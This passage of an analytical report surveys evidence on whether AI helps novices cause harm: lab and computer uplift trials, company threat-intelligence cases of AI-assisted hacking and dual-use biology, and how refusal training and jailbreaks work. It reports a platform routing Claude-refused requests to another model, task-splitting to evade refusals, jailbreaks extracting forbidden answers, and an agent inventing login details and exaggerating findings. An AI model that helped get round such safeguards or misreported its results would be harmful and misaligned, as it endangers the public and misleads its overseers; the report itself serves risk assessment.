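Novices may also benefit from the testers' skill, because one expert can build good software for a cyber agent and share it with thousands of people. The creators of WannaCry similarly used an attack tool that others had written. A novice who has to describe a failing cell culture accurately has no comparable shortcut. Expert testers do not always find a model's limits, either. In a statement quoted in The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026), AISI called its Zero Energy results "a floor, not a ceiling", because larger budgets or better tools might have improved them.

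### The developers' own judgements

AI companies use such tests to decide whether a model has crossed a danger threshold that calls for stronger safeguards. In July 2025, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT agent as "High" capability in biology. OpenAI defines High as the ability to meaningfully help a novice create a known biological or chemical threat. It said it had no definitive evidence that ChatGPT agent could do this and was acting as a precaution.

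Anthropic judged in 2026 that its threshold for non-novel chemical or biological weapons had been reached, but not its threshold for novel ones. The first finding matters more for weak actors, because a novice has little need for a new pathogen when known ones are dangerous enough, and designing one would add steps. AISI's published tests of Mythos Preview covered cyberattacks, so they are not a check on Anthropic's judgement about biology.

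OpenAI's highest level for cyber, "Critical", roughly means that a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real systems without human help, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such targets from a general goal. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published on 7 August, OpenAI said that it could not rule out this level for the forthcoming Astra model. It rated Astra "Critical" in September and restricted access to the model's full cyber capabilities.

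Outside tests partly support the rating. Irregular, which worked with OpenAI on its evaluation, found no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, the kind that the definition of Critical concerns. AISI's Zero Energy results, three months later, fit the definition better because the models devised their own attack on a protected network. *2 modele OpenAI au compromis autonom „Zero Energy”*, from the Romanian news site cursdeguvernare.ro, reports that this behaviour supports OpenAI's rating of both models. But Zero Energy was a simulation with nobody defending it, and OpenAI itself wrote the threshold and decided when Astra had crossed it.

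In biology, the newest tests are moving away from the problems a novice would face. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one test in which the model predicts the results of 21 unpublished experiments and another in which it invents new computational biology methods. An outside group, Sequitur Research, tested how much of a simulated laboratory workflow the model could carry out by itself. The first two abilities would mainly help people who already know a lot of biology. The workflow test is more relevant to weak actors, because an agent that could run a laboratory would replace much of the skill they lack, though they would still need a laboratory.

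## Trials that compare novices with and without AI

Uplift depends on what a person manages to do with a model's advice. The same novice can't learn a skill from scratch twice, once with AI and once without, so researchers run randomised controlled trials. They randomly assign people to a group with AI or a group with only the internet and give both groups the same work. With enough participants, random assignment spreads talent, patience and earlier training about evenly, so AI is the only systematic difference between the groups. Comparing people who chose to use AI with people who did not would be much less informative, because keener novices might be more likely to choose AI.

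The earliest studies tested planning rather than laboratory work. In 2023, Soice and colleagues had students without scientific training question chatbots for an hour about how someone might cause a pandemic. The chatbots gave relevant information, but the study had no comparison group and so could not measure uplift. In 2024, RAND had 36 experts, students and novices plan biological attacks, some with a language model and some with only the internet. The plans scored slightly lower with one model and slightly higher with another, but neither difference was statistically significant. Some participants also struggled with the models' refusals to answer. The same year, OpenAI tested 50 people with doctorates and 50 students, giving half of them a version of GPT-4 with fewer restrictions. On a ten-point scale, accuracy was 0.88 points higher with the model for the experts and 0.25 points higher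 for the students, but neither gain was statistically significant.

### A trial in the laboratory

The few studies of hands-on work published before 2026 were very small, short or both. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial. Active Site, a non-profit in Massachusetts, ran it between June and August 2025 with 153 adults who had at most two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Most were undergraduates and half came from biological fields, so they probably knew more biology than the loner Amodei has in mind.

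The participants came to the laboratory for 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence:

- measuring very small volumes of liquid accurately
- keeping human cells alive and growing (cell culture)
- joining pieces of DNA into plasmids (molecular cloning)
- using cells to produce a harmless virus of a kind common in gene therapy
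- measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

Hong and colleagues call the middle three tasks the core sequence. They gave participants a goal for each task and a fully equipped laboratory, but no protocols and no teaching except in safety. Participants had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones, and they could try each task as often as they liked.

The trial randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet group. The AI group could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI, including o3, Claude Opus 4 and, once it came out, GPT-5. These models had no safety classifiers. All participants had four hours of training in using language models before they learned their group. Filters blocked AI tools for the internet group. Four people admitted occasional use, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

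The staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. Hong and colleagues had also registered completion of the core sequence as their main measure in advance, so they could not pick a more favourable one afterwards. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the sequence (5.2 per cent), as did five of the 76 with only the internet (6.6 per cent).

### What nine completions can show

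If two more people in the AI group had succeeded, that group would have had the higher completion rate. The ratio of the AI group's completion rate to the other group's is 0.79, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The result is therefore compatible with AI cutting the completion rate by three-quarters or making it more than two and a half times as high.

The trial was large enough to detect the effect its designers expected. They had assumed completion rates of 18.8 per cent without AI and 40.4 per cent with it, or about 14 completions in one group and 31 in the other. At the internet group's actual completion rate, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73 per cent chance of detecting a tripling. It therefore cannot show that AI made no difference. It is much better evidence against a very large effect, because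 a group of 77 people with a true completion rate near 40.4 per cent would almost never have only four successes.

Other specialists had also expected more uplift. In *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, Parry, Williams and colleagues report a survey of 30 biosecurity experts, 17 virologists and 30 superforecasters (people with a record of accurate predictions). All made their forecasts before knowing the outcome.

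| Estimate of core-sequence completion | Internet only | AI and internet |
|---|---|---|
| Virologists (median) | 30% | 40% |
| Trial designers | 18.8% | 40.4% |
| All forecasters (median) | 12% | 27% |
| Superforecasters (median) | 8% | 16% |
| Actual result | 6.6% | 5.2% |

The virologists overestimated the novices most, perhaps because they had forgotten how hard the work is for a beginner. After seeing the results, the forecasters lowered their median estimate of the chance of a large human-caused outbreak in 2028 from 0.3 to 0.2 per cent. They said they would raise it to 0.7 per cent if a repeat of the trial found 25 per cent completion with AI and 5 per cent without. So a fivefold difference in completion would only roughly double their original estimate. That seems reasonable, since their definition of an outbreak includes accidents and an attacker needs more than laboratory skill.

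### Signs of a smaller benefit

The AI group did better on some of the trial's other measures. In cell culture, 68.8 per cent of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3 per cent of the internet group. If AI made no difference, a gap at least this large in its favour would still appear about 6 per cent of the time (P = 0.059), just above the usual 5 per cent cut-off. Among the 128 people who attended nearly every session, the success rates were 79.7 and 62.5 per cent, and the P value fell below the cut-off. However, this was one of several comparisons, and the more comparisons researchers make, the more likely one is to fall below the cut-off by chance. The AI group also succeeded in cell culture about six days sooner and in fewer attempts, which makes a real benefit on this task more plausible.

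Hong and colleagues also combined all five tasks in a statistical model that accounted for differences in task difficulty and participants' ability. They estimated that AI makes success on a typical task of this kind 1.42 times as likely, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The model gives an 85.5 per cent probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial because participants completed so few tasks, so it deserves less weight than the measure they had registered.

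Even the top of that interval is well below the increase that the more alarming forecasts depend on. Righetti, who is also a senior author of the trial, had estimated that competent AI coaches could increase the number of people able to engineer a virus about elevenfold. The two figures do not measure quite the same thing, because completing a task in a stocked laboratory is only part of engineering a virus. But an assistant that raised success by 42 per cent would add far fewer people to N than Righetti's competent coach.

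The AI group also got further into the tasks. Hong and colleagues divided the last four tasks into 22 steps, and 21 of those steps were completed by a larger share of the AI group than of the group without AI. Using a statistical model, they estimated an 81 to 96 per cent probability that AI helped people progress, depending on the task. Partial progress doesn't produce a virus, so this matters only if people who get partway would finish with more time, and the eight-week trial was too short to find out whether they would.

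Uplift was small or absent, but five people completed the core sequence using only the internet. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* reports Righetti's view that nobody should dismiss the fact that any novices succeeded. The number of people able to carry out an attack depends on what they can do with all the help available to them, whether it comes from a chatbot or a video. The trial did not measure that number, because the organisers provided the laboratory and materials, and participants did the tasks separately rather than as one continuous project.

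### A trial at the computer

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) found a much larger effect. They gave novices eight sets of biology problems to solve on a computer, including questions from the Virology Capabilities Test, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten people without a scientific or technical background answered the written questions, alternating between problems with and without AI. Another 47, who had technical backgrounds and could program, did the longer design and coding tasks, each only with AI or only without it. The AI users could use several models from the first half of 2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and, from partway through the study, Claude Opus 4.

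Zhang and colleagues report that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as novices without it, but this figure is an odds ratio (95 per cent interval 2.63 to 6.87). Accuracy itself was about three and a half times as high with AI, at a little over 17 per cent compared with about 5 per cent, so most answers were still wrong. The interval is far above 1, which makes luck a very unlikely explanation for the difference.

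On the Virology Capabilities Test, novices scored 27.7 per cent with AI and 5.1 per cent without it, while experts using only the internet scored 22.2 per cent. On a related test about human pathogens, novices scored 41.3 per cent with AI and 10.4 per cent without it, and experts scored 31.0 per cent. Novices with AI beat the experts on three of the four tests for which Zhang and colleagues had expert scores, but scored lower on the fourth, about molecular biology (25.3 against 32.5 per cent). The experts had only 15 to 30 minutes per question, less than the novices had, so novices with AI would not necessarily beat experts given equal time.

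AI made no clear difference on one of the eight sets, a long virology design problem on which the internet group scored 58.2 per cent and the AI group 53.4. Zhang and colleagues had given all participants the scientific paper the problem was based on, and they suspect that this removed most of the need for help. They also left out part of the instructions by mistake, so the result is hard to interpret. If their explanation is right, much of AI's benefit on the other sets came from helping participants find the relevant knowledge, and AI would help an attacker less if they already had the right paper.

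The models often scored higher alone than novices did with AI. On the molecular biology test, the best model scored 49.2 per cent, almost twice as much as the novices with AI. On LAB-Bench, another set of biology questions, the best model scored 60.5 per cent and the novices with AI scored 42.2 per cent. Novices with AI scored higher on Humanity's Last Exam, a broad test of expert knowledge, with 27.8 per cent against 21.1 per cent for the best model. But a few participants had found questions from that test online, and Zhang and colleagues stopped collecting answers to it early, so this result is weak evidence that people improve on the models.

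### How both results can be true

A written test only requires a correct answer, but in a laboratory the novice must also carry it out, and a mistake in one step can ruin all the later ones. Olvera argues in *Tacit Knowledge* that instructions were never the hard part of biology. Even moving liquid with a pipette depends on a feel for the material, and students sometimes need more than 50 attempts to get it right. Hong and colleagues saw something similar in their first task, where so few participants met the standard that the researchers lowered the requirement for advancing on the second day.

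Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026), in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, reply that the simplest way to misuse biology needs only basic laboratory skills, so inexperience offers little protection. The cell culture results support them to some extent. Experts regard cell culture as a skill people learn from a mentor, because it requires clean technique and the ability to recognise healthy cells, yet more than half of the internet group managed it without one. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Some tacit knowledge is apparently easy to learn from videos and practice, and a chatbot adds less where that is true.

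In molecular cloning, however, the models themselves were part of the problem. Choosing the right pieces of DNA takes no manual skill, yet many people in the AI group chose wrongly. Hong and colleagues counted 56 of the 60 who ordered materials for the task as having ordered the right ones, but only 12 went on to make the correct plasmids. Those figures suggested that most had failed at the lab work, but Rodriguez and colleagues checked the laboratory notebooks and found that many had ordered wrong pieces along with the right ones. In their final attempts, 27 people used a wrong combination of pieces and four more used a wrong method.

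That leaves 29 people who could have succeeded, and 12 of them did, so the success rate at the bench was 41 per cent, not the 21 per cent that the original count implied. The higher figure may overstate how well novices in general would do, since people careful enough to choose correctly were probably also careful in the lab. It still suggests that a model that gave better advice about DNA could have helped more people succeed without teaching them any manual skill. Hong and colleagues found that the AI group placed its first orders sooner than the internet group, but that the two groups asked for correct materials at similar rates.

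The results also depend on how people use a model. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, notes in a commentary on the trial that such studies measure both a model's ability and its users' ability to draw on it. In the laboratory trial, 40 per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although the models could have examined a photograph of a culture that was growing poorly. More practice alone does not seem to be enough, because people who used the models more were no more likely to succeed in cell culture. Some of the novices in the computer trial had tested language models and written prompts before, which may have given them an advantage.

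The two trials seem to support opposite conclusions about whether novices should defer to AI models. In the computer trial, Zhang and colleagues found that novices who deferred more to the models tended to score higher, and 83.1 per cent of those with AI had tried to verify what they were told. In the laboratory trial, people often trusted answers that Joe Torres of Active Site described to Hindustan Times as plausible but wrong. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley told the newspaper that people who need a model's help will not know when it is giving them bad advice. Even when novices with AI in the computer trial said they were completely certain, they were right only about 45 per cent of the time.

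This weakness protects the public only while models are often wrong. A novice who blindly followed a reliable model would do well, at least until the work required hands-on skill.

### Trials by AI companies

The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025) describes a trial that Anthropic ran in 2025. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a full plan for acquiring a biological weapon. One group had only basic internet resources, while another also had Claude with its safeguards removed. The consulting firm Deloitte marked the plans against a detailed rubric. Zhang and colleagues write that Anthropic's trials of this kind showed notable uplift and contributed to its decision to apply stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4. Ho and Berg note in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* (2025) that Anthropic called that decision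 "precautionary and provisional".

With eight to ten people in a group, one or two unusually able participants could shift the average considerably. The participants also wrote plans without having to carry them out, and the laboratory trial found little uplift in work at the bench. Anthropic designed the trial of its own product, but an outside firm marked the plans, which gave the results some independence. As of July 2025, the Future of Life Institute listed no human uplift trial for six other developers, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta. It presumably left out OpenAI's 2024 study because that study concerned an older model.

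Anthropic has since compared specialists, rather than novices, with and without a 2026 model. According to Hindustan Times, people with doctorates who used Claude Mythos or Opus worked much faster and wrote better protocols for difficult virology experiments than those with only the internet. Every protocol still contained an error serious enough to make a real experiment fail. The models also tended to encourage unworkable ideas when an expert proposed them. If experts missed these errors, novices would be even more likely to, though a specialist might find and correct some of them while doing the experiment.

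### What nobody has tested

Both large trials used models from 2025. Torres says newer models seem less likely to invent plausible but wrong DNA sequences, and Rodriguez and colleagues expect that a trial with better models could find more uplift. In May 2026, Active Site planned to publish a follow-up trial later that year, but the results do not appear to be public yet. After learning the outcome of the first trial, the forecasters surveyed by Parry and colleagues predicted that 7 per cent of people with AI would complete the core sequence if Active Site repeated the trial in 2026, and 11 per cent if it did so in 2030. Parry and colleagues note that scores on written tests have risen faster than most forecasters expected.

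The laboratory trial also had people work alone, for at most 156 hours each, and forbade them to study at home. A determined attacker could spend a year on the project, and a small group could have its most dexterous member do the laboratory work and its most skilled AI user question the model. Neither trial tested what such a group could do, or how much several months of training with AI would help. Torres told Hindustan Times that the field still lacks good data on whether AI helps experienced laboratory workers or skilled AI users more. Real attackers would also have to find materials, set up a laboratory and avoid attention, which the participants did not have to do. These omissions bias the results in opposite directions, and there is no reason to expect the biases to cancel out.

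The laboratory trial used a harmless virus because making a dangerous one would probably violate the Biological Weapons Convention. Unlike a real attacker, its participants therefore did not have to protect themselves from the virus they worked with.

A trial of cyberattacks would have fewer of these problems, since researchers can build a realistic network without endangering anyone. Because AI agents can do much of the work, the trial would mainly test whether untrained people can obtain a capable agent, direct it and recover when it gets stuck.

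Trials are also slow. METR puts the cost of the laboratory trial at $1.9 million, comparable to developing a leading set of biology questions, but the trial took a team of four more than a year. Four new frontier models came out while it was under way, and companies usually release a model within days or a few weeks of finishing it. METR proposes running large trials about twice a year and using written tests in between. If a later trial showed more uplift than expected, a company could tighten the safeguards on a hosted model, but not on an open-weight one.

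## Records of real misuse

Unlike participants in a trial, real attackers intend harm and face people trying to catch them, so records of what they have done with AI may show whether unskilled people are already causing harm that used to take an expert. Much of the detailed public evidence comes from Anthropic, whose investigators can examine suspicious accounts and sometimes find an attack still in progress. They can usually tell what an attacker did, but it is much less clear what that attacker could have done without AI.

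### Criminals with and without skill

Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) describes a criminal who used Claude Code, the company's programming agent, to break into networks, steal data and threaten to publish it. The campaign may have affected 17 or more organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude helped decide which data to take, used stolen financial records to estimate how much each victim could pay, and wrote ransom notes demanding up to about $500,000.

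Anthropic calls the operation sophisticated, though it could pass for the work of a beginner with a good tool. The criminal had given the agent a written guide to preferred methods and choosing targets, which suggests they already knew how such attacks work. AI seems mainly to have saved them labour, letting one person do the work of a criminal team.

The same report has better evidence about unskilled attackers. Someone in Britain was selling ransomware, which encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays, for $400 to $1,200 on criminal forums. The seller seemed unable to program the encryption or fix faults without Claude, yet the product could evade some security software. Anthropic says such work would previously have taken years of training. The report does not identify anyone who bought the software or was attacked with it, so the case is evidence that AI gave the seller a new ability,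 but not that much harm followed.

People who rely heavily on AI can still be skilled. A Russian-speaking programmer in the report also depended on Claude to write malware, but knew a great deal about the inner workings of Windows.

North Korea's remote IT workers are harder to classify because they can be novices individually but work for a state. They take jobs at foreign companies under false identities to earn money for the regime, which used to train them for years. Anthropic found workers who held engineering jobs but could not write basic code or a professional email without Claude. AI can therefore let a powerful actor skip training people, as well as help weak actors who have no training.

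### A state-sponsored campaign for comparison

In September 2025, Anthropic detected an espionage campaign by a group it calls GTG-1002, which it believes was sponsored by the Chinese state. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies and government agencies, and broke into a handful of them. Anthropic's model Claude did 80 to 90 per cent of the tactical work. In one example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, exploiting it and exploring the network, while a human operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing its findings and approving the attack.

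GTG-1002 relied mostly on freely available security tools, which is one reason Anthropic expects less experienced attackers to copy it. But the group was well resourced and had built its own software to coordinate the agents. Its operators also had to check Claude's results, because the model exaggerated some and invented others, such as login details that did not work. A professional can usually test login details quickly, but a novice might not realise they need testing.

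Within a year, attackers no longer had to build the coordinating software themselves, because anyone could download programs that did much of the coordination. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) reports that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated.

### The Mexican government breach

Between late December 2025 and mid-February 2026, someone broke into nine Mexican government agencies using Claude Code and OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The Israeli company Gambit Security reconstructed the intrusion from recovered forensic material, according to VPN Central's *AI-assisted breach hit nine Mexican government agencies, report says*. The case is useful because the evidence comes from an outside company rather than an AI company examining its own users, and because it covers two companies' models.

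TechRadar's *Hackers use Claude and ChatGPT in a significant evolution in offensive capability* reports Gambit's finding that AI generated and ran about 75 per cent of the commands sent to the agencies' computers. Expert Insights' *Solo Hacker Used Claude and ChatGPT to Steal 195 Million Mexican Government* (2026) puts the theft at 195 million citizen records. Mexico has only about 130 million people, so the theft must have affected fewer than 195 million people. ThreatCluster's *AI driven cyberattack targets Mexican government data*, a summary on a news aggregator, says that the Mexican authorities denied any confirmed breach. The claims about the scale of the theft therefore come largely from Gambit, a young security company that benefits from attention to such threats.

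Claims Journal's *Hacker Used Anthropic’s Claude to Steal Sensitive Mexican Data* (2026) reported that the attacker was still unknown when Gambit first published its findings, so it is hard to say what the attacker could do before using AI. Expert Insights mentions a mixture of manual techniques and AI automation, which suggests some skill. ThreatCluster's *AI-Driven Cyberattack Compromises Nine Mexican Government Agencies* describes the agencies' outdated security practices as a significant factor in the breach. The breach fits Murphy and Stone's argument that AI mostly endangers organisations that were already easy to attack but had not been worth the effort.

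### Two students and a hacktivist

A group in the Chinese city of Changsha targeted about 50 organisations around the world. Anthropic identified two of the group's operators as undergraduates studying computer and communication engineering. One had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job in offensive hacking at another. The group took students' personal data from an education company and citizens' names and addresses from a government agency in South-East Asia.

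The group's research is more striking than its thefts. It set up agents to search security products and network equipment for flaws around the clock. One of these projects produced more than a dozen possible zero days in a month. Members also confirmed several previously unknown flaws in a major security product by testing them in their own laboratory. Before AI, two undergraduates might well have been in Shevlane and Dafoe's "Goldilocks zone", able to apply published discoveries but not to make them, and their group was now making discoveries. But they were not novices, and Anthropic classes the operation as espionage, so they may not have been weak actors.

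A French-speaking hacktivist (someone who hacks for political reasons) is closer to the lone attacker in Bostrom's argument. In the spring of 2026, this person used Claude to attack European political parties, media organisations and think tanks, and got into at least 14 of 42 targets. One intrusion yielded about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. The hacktivist then built a website where anyone could search by name for people linked to a political movement. Anthropic presents the case as an example of AI turning low-level hacktivists into advanced attackers, but does not establish how skilled this one was to begin with.

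| Case | Attacker | Earlier skill | What AI added | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data extortion, 2025 | One criminal | Apparently considerable | Labour and speed | At least 17 organisations potentially affected |
| Ransomware sales, 2025 | One seller in Britain | Apparently little | Ability to write the software | No victims identified |
| GTG-1002, 2025 | State-sponsored group | Professional | 80–90% of tactical work | A handful of intrusions among about 30 targets |
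| Mexican agencies, 2025–26 | One unidentified person | Unknown, probably some | About 75% of remote commands | 195 million records taken, according to Gambit |
| Changsha group, 2026 | Several people, including two students | Technical training | Continuous search for flaws and targets | About 50 targets, some of them breached |
| Political hacking, 2026 | One hacktivist | Unclear | Attack tools and management of agents | At least 14 of 42 targets breached |

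Anthropic concludes that sophisticated attacks "no longer require sophisticated attackers". The ransomware seller is a good example, but most of the other cases show only that one person or a small group can now do the work of many. These cases are weak evidence that AI increases N, the number of people able to attack, and better evidence that it increases the number of attacks each person can carry out. More attacks per person is still dangerous if devastation would take many separate cyberattacks, because a few attackers could carry out many of them.

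The harm in these cases was theft, extortion and loss of privacy, far below Bostrom's threshold for devastation. The attackers also used familiar methods, such as stolen passwords and unpatched software. In a separate study, Anthropic recorded 13,873 observations of malicious activity, all of which fitted a standard catalogue of attack techniques. The study covered 832 accounts that Anthropic had banned by March 2026, and about two-thirds of them had used AI to write malware, according to Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI Threat Intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* (2026).

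These records also lag behind what AI can do. None of the cyber operations in the September 2026 report used a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, the first model to complete AISI's simulated attack on a company network.

### Biology: scientists, not novices

The September 2026 report also includes five biological cases. Anthropic believes that no private company had previously published evidence of possible misuse of its products for biological weapons. All five involved working scientists, and the company does not claim that any of them meant to cause harm. It was worried because the research was dual-use, users had hidden their location to evade its ban on access from certain countries, and in some cases there were links to the military or the state.

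One case began with a grant application for research at a military institute on making a mosquito-borne virus spread more easily and evade immunity. Anthropic's classifier blocked the user's requests, but the user was on a platform that served dozens of life scientists. Its developers had set it up so that another company's model handled requests Claude refused.

In another case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks while planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals. Classifiers on Anthropic's more capable models kept the researcher on its weakest models. Anthropic judged that Claude had provided limited uplift, mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design.

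Claude Opus 5 contributed much more to a grant application for research on relatives of the smallpox virus. It drafted the whole application in about an hour, including the central hypothesis and the experimental design. The classifier did not intervene, because the stated aim was to weaken a virus. The remaining two researchers used Claude to design or modify toxins, largely for medical purposes, and one told it to keep the toxins' identities vague in progress reports. Anthropic had designed the classifier to keep novices away from known weapons, so the classifier let most of this work through.

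Some press reports made these cases sound more alarming than Anthropic did. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* presents them as work on weapons. Anthropic says that the research could support weapons development, but that the cases are not evidence that an attack is imminent. Its staff reviewed 30 days of activity linked to hostile states' institutions and found about 35 research projects, most of them ordinary civilian science.

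The five cases provide little evidence about weak actors. The scientists already had training, colleagues and in some cases high-security laboratories, so even without AI they would have had most of the components of an attack. The cases are more relevant to the risks from states and accidents.

A group in northern Yemen that was developing guided rockets and missiles used Claude in a similar way. Its members already had engineering expertise and hardware, and they used the model in place of software engineers. They test-fired a rocket, apparently without success, and returned to Claude within hours to find out why. The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons* notes that the context points to the Houthi militia. The Houthis govern much of the country's north and are not a weak actor.

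### An alleged plot and an official warning

Police in the Indian state of Gujarat arrested a doctor in November 2025 and accused him of preparing ricin, a plant toxin, for a terrorist attack. The case comes up in discussions of AI and terrorism, but it is unclear whether he learned anything from AI that he could not have learned from a search engine or his medical training. Ricin also does not spread from person to person, so even a successful attack would not have started an epidemic.

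Ken McCallum, the head of the British security service MI5, discussed the misuse of AI for biological weapons in his annual speech on 13 October 2026. LBC's *AI could give terrorists access to bioweapons if guardrails fail* quotes him as saying that he gave this more weight than any other misuse of AI, but that it was "not yet realised". He said that relatively unsophisticated people might gain new capabilities if AI companies' safeguards failed. He added that terrorists had wanted chemical, biological or radiological weapons for decades and had not found them easy to get.

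MI5 has seen terrorists take an interest in AI for more ordinary purposes. In October 2025, McCallum said would-be terrorists were trying to use it for propaganda, researching weapons and scouting targets, as Antena 3's *Șeful MI5 avertizează* reported. A year later, he said MI5 had caught terrorists trying to use AI to improve their reconnaissance and methods of attack. By then MI5 had also set up a centre to assess AI threats, which he said would "separate the bluster from the realities", according to CNA's *AI could 'change the stakes' on bioweapons*.

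Outsiders cannot check the intelligence behind these statements, and a security service has reasons to emphasise threats. But MI5 investigates people, so it can notice suspects whichever AI model they use. Its judgement that AI-assisted biological terrorism had not yet happened is therefore a useful addition to the companies' reports.

### Does AI mainly help experts?

Filippa Lentzos, who studies biological threats at King's College London, and others argue that AI mainly helps people who already have expertise. An expert knows what to ask, recognises a bad answer and has the skill to act on a good one. The biological cases, the Yemeni group and most of the cyber cases fit this argument well. OpenAI's 2024 planning study also weakly supports it.

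If AI multiplies existing ability, it makes little difference to someone who has almost none. For example, if it tripled everyone's chance of carrying out a successful attack, an expert's chance might rise from 10 to 30 per cent and a novice's from 0.1 to 0.3 per cent. The total risk would triple, but novices would account for the same share of it as before. The claim that AI turns weak actors into the main danger requires AI to supply abilities that novices do not have at all.

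The case of the British ransomware seller suggests that this can happen in software. Claude wrote code the seller apparently could not have written, and the code needed no further manual skill to work. No publicly documented biological case comes close. The earlier division of an attack into components would predict this difference, because a model can deliver a finished program but not a finished pathogen. Lentzos's argument may also weaken as models become more reliable.

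A common reply is that past records would not reveal the risk of a rare catastrophe, and the record since AI became capable is especially short. Suppose it covers two years and attacks happen independently at a constant average rate. The probability of no attacks in that time would be below 5 per cent only if the average were above about 1.5 a year.

The reply is correct about completed attacks, but people could give it no matter how long passed without one. Failed and abandoned attempts should be more common than successful ones, and they would provide an earlier test. Aum Shinrikyo failed for years before it killed anyone with sarin. If AI were bringing many novices close to a biological weapon, police should eventually find untrained people who had got further than untrained people used to. One well-documented arrest of this kind would be stronger evidence about that risk than any number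 of scientists using Claude to write grant applications.

### Who gets into the records

The lack of such a case is reassuring only to the extent that someone would have noticed one. According to its *Threat Intelligence*, Anthropic finds misuse through its own detection tools, its enforcement staff, outside intelligence partners and public sources. It can see what people do with Claude, but usually not what they do elsewhere. For example, the platform for life scientists was passing some of its most sensitive requests to another company, and a Chinese researcher who used Claude to build targeting software was also running a separate model on an internal network. An attacker who used only a privately run open-weight model would be missing from these reports.

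Companies also choose which cases to publish. Anthropic says its examples "aren't typical misuse" and that it picked the most notable and novel ones. In biology, it deliberately described users whose intentions were hard to read. It expects its safeguards to stop people who openly ask for help with a weapon, and regards such openness as a sign that someone is not very sophisticated. The five cases would therefore have involved experts even if large numbers of novices had tried and failed, so they cannot show that experts are the main users of AI for dangerous biology.

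A company's interests could bias its selection of cases in either direction. Publishing a dramatic case advertises the power of its model and the vigilance of its staff, and may support its arguments for regulation. But a case in which its product contributed to serious harm would be embarrassing and could lead to lawsuits. A ban may also end a campaign before anyone can tell how much damage it would have done.

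The weakest part of most of these reports is their estimate of the attacker's skill, which investigators have to infer largely from what people type. Someone who asks Claude to write an encryption routine may be unable to write one or may want to save time, as many professional programmers now do. Investigators could be more confident about the student in Changsha, because they knew about an internship and a job application. Court cases could provide this sort of evidence more often by establishing what a defendant had studied, what they had tried before using AI, and where they had got stuck.

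## Tests of refusal training and adversarial robustness

A safeguard that stops people who openly ask for help with a weapon may still fail against a weak actor who hides the purpose of a request or tries to bypass the safeguard. Adversarial robustness is how well a safeguard holds when a user deliberately tries to defeat it.

### How refusal training works

Developers start with a collection of requests. Some are harmful, such as a request for instructions for making mustard gas, and others look similar but are harmless, such as a request for a mustard recipe. People or another AI model then write a good answer to each request, or compare several of the model's answers, preferring refusals for the harmful requests and useful answers for the harmless ones. The developers then adjust the model's weights to make the preferred kind of answer more likely.

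In one common version, a second model learns from these comparisons to give every answer a score. If answers A and B have scores r_A and r_B, the second model assumes that a rater prefers A with probability

1 / (1 + e^(−(r_A − r_B))).

A refusal that scores two points more than a set of instructions would be preferred about 88 per cent of the time. Training then pushes the language model towards high-scoring answers.

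Refusal training teaches a model only to recognise and decline certain requests, and the model may not recognise a disguised one. The dangerous knowledge stays in the weights because a refusal gets the same score whether or not the model could have answered, and because the model needs much of the same chemistry to answer harmless questions. AISI found that jailbreaks could extract forbidden answers almost as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

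Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tried thousands of jailbreak prompts on Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and refusal training alone blocked 14 per cent of them. The researchers had chosen prompts that worked on a model without safeguards, so the result does not mean Claude would answer most ordinary requests for help with a weapon.

### Students, attackers and divided tasks

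Developers could train a model to refuse anything connected with a dangerous subject, but it would then be useless to many students, doctors and security staff. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) gives the example of captopril, a drug for high blood pressure that scientists developed by isolating toxic parts of snake venom. Making a live vaccine likewise involves growing the pathogen it protects against. A student and an attacker could ask about either process in the same words.

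Cybersecurity has the same problem. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories: prohibited uses such as building ransomware, high-risk dual uses, low-risk dual uses, and benign uses such as installing patches. Writing code to exploit a flaw is a high-risk dual use, but professional testers do it routinely with the network owner's permission, which a model usually cannot check.

A user can also divide a harmful task into parts that look harmless. A burglar might ask one question about a make of lock and another about when a street is quiet, and only someone who saw both would suspect anything. But the user has to know how to divide the task and combine the answers. Experts can do this more easily than novices, who need the most help from the model.

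### Adversarial training and classifiers

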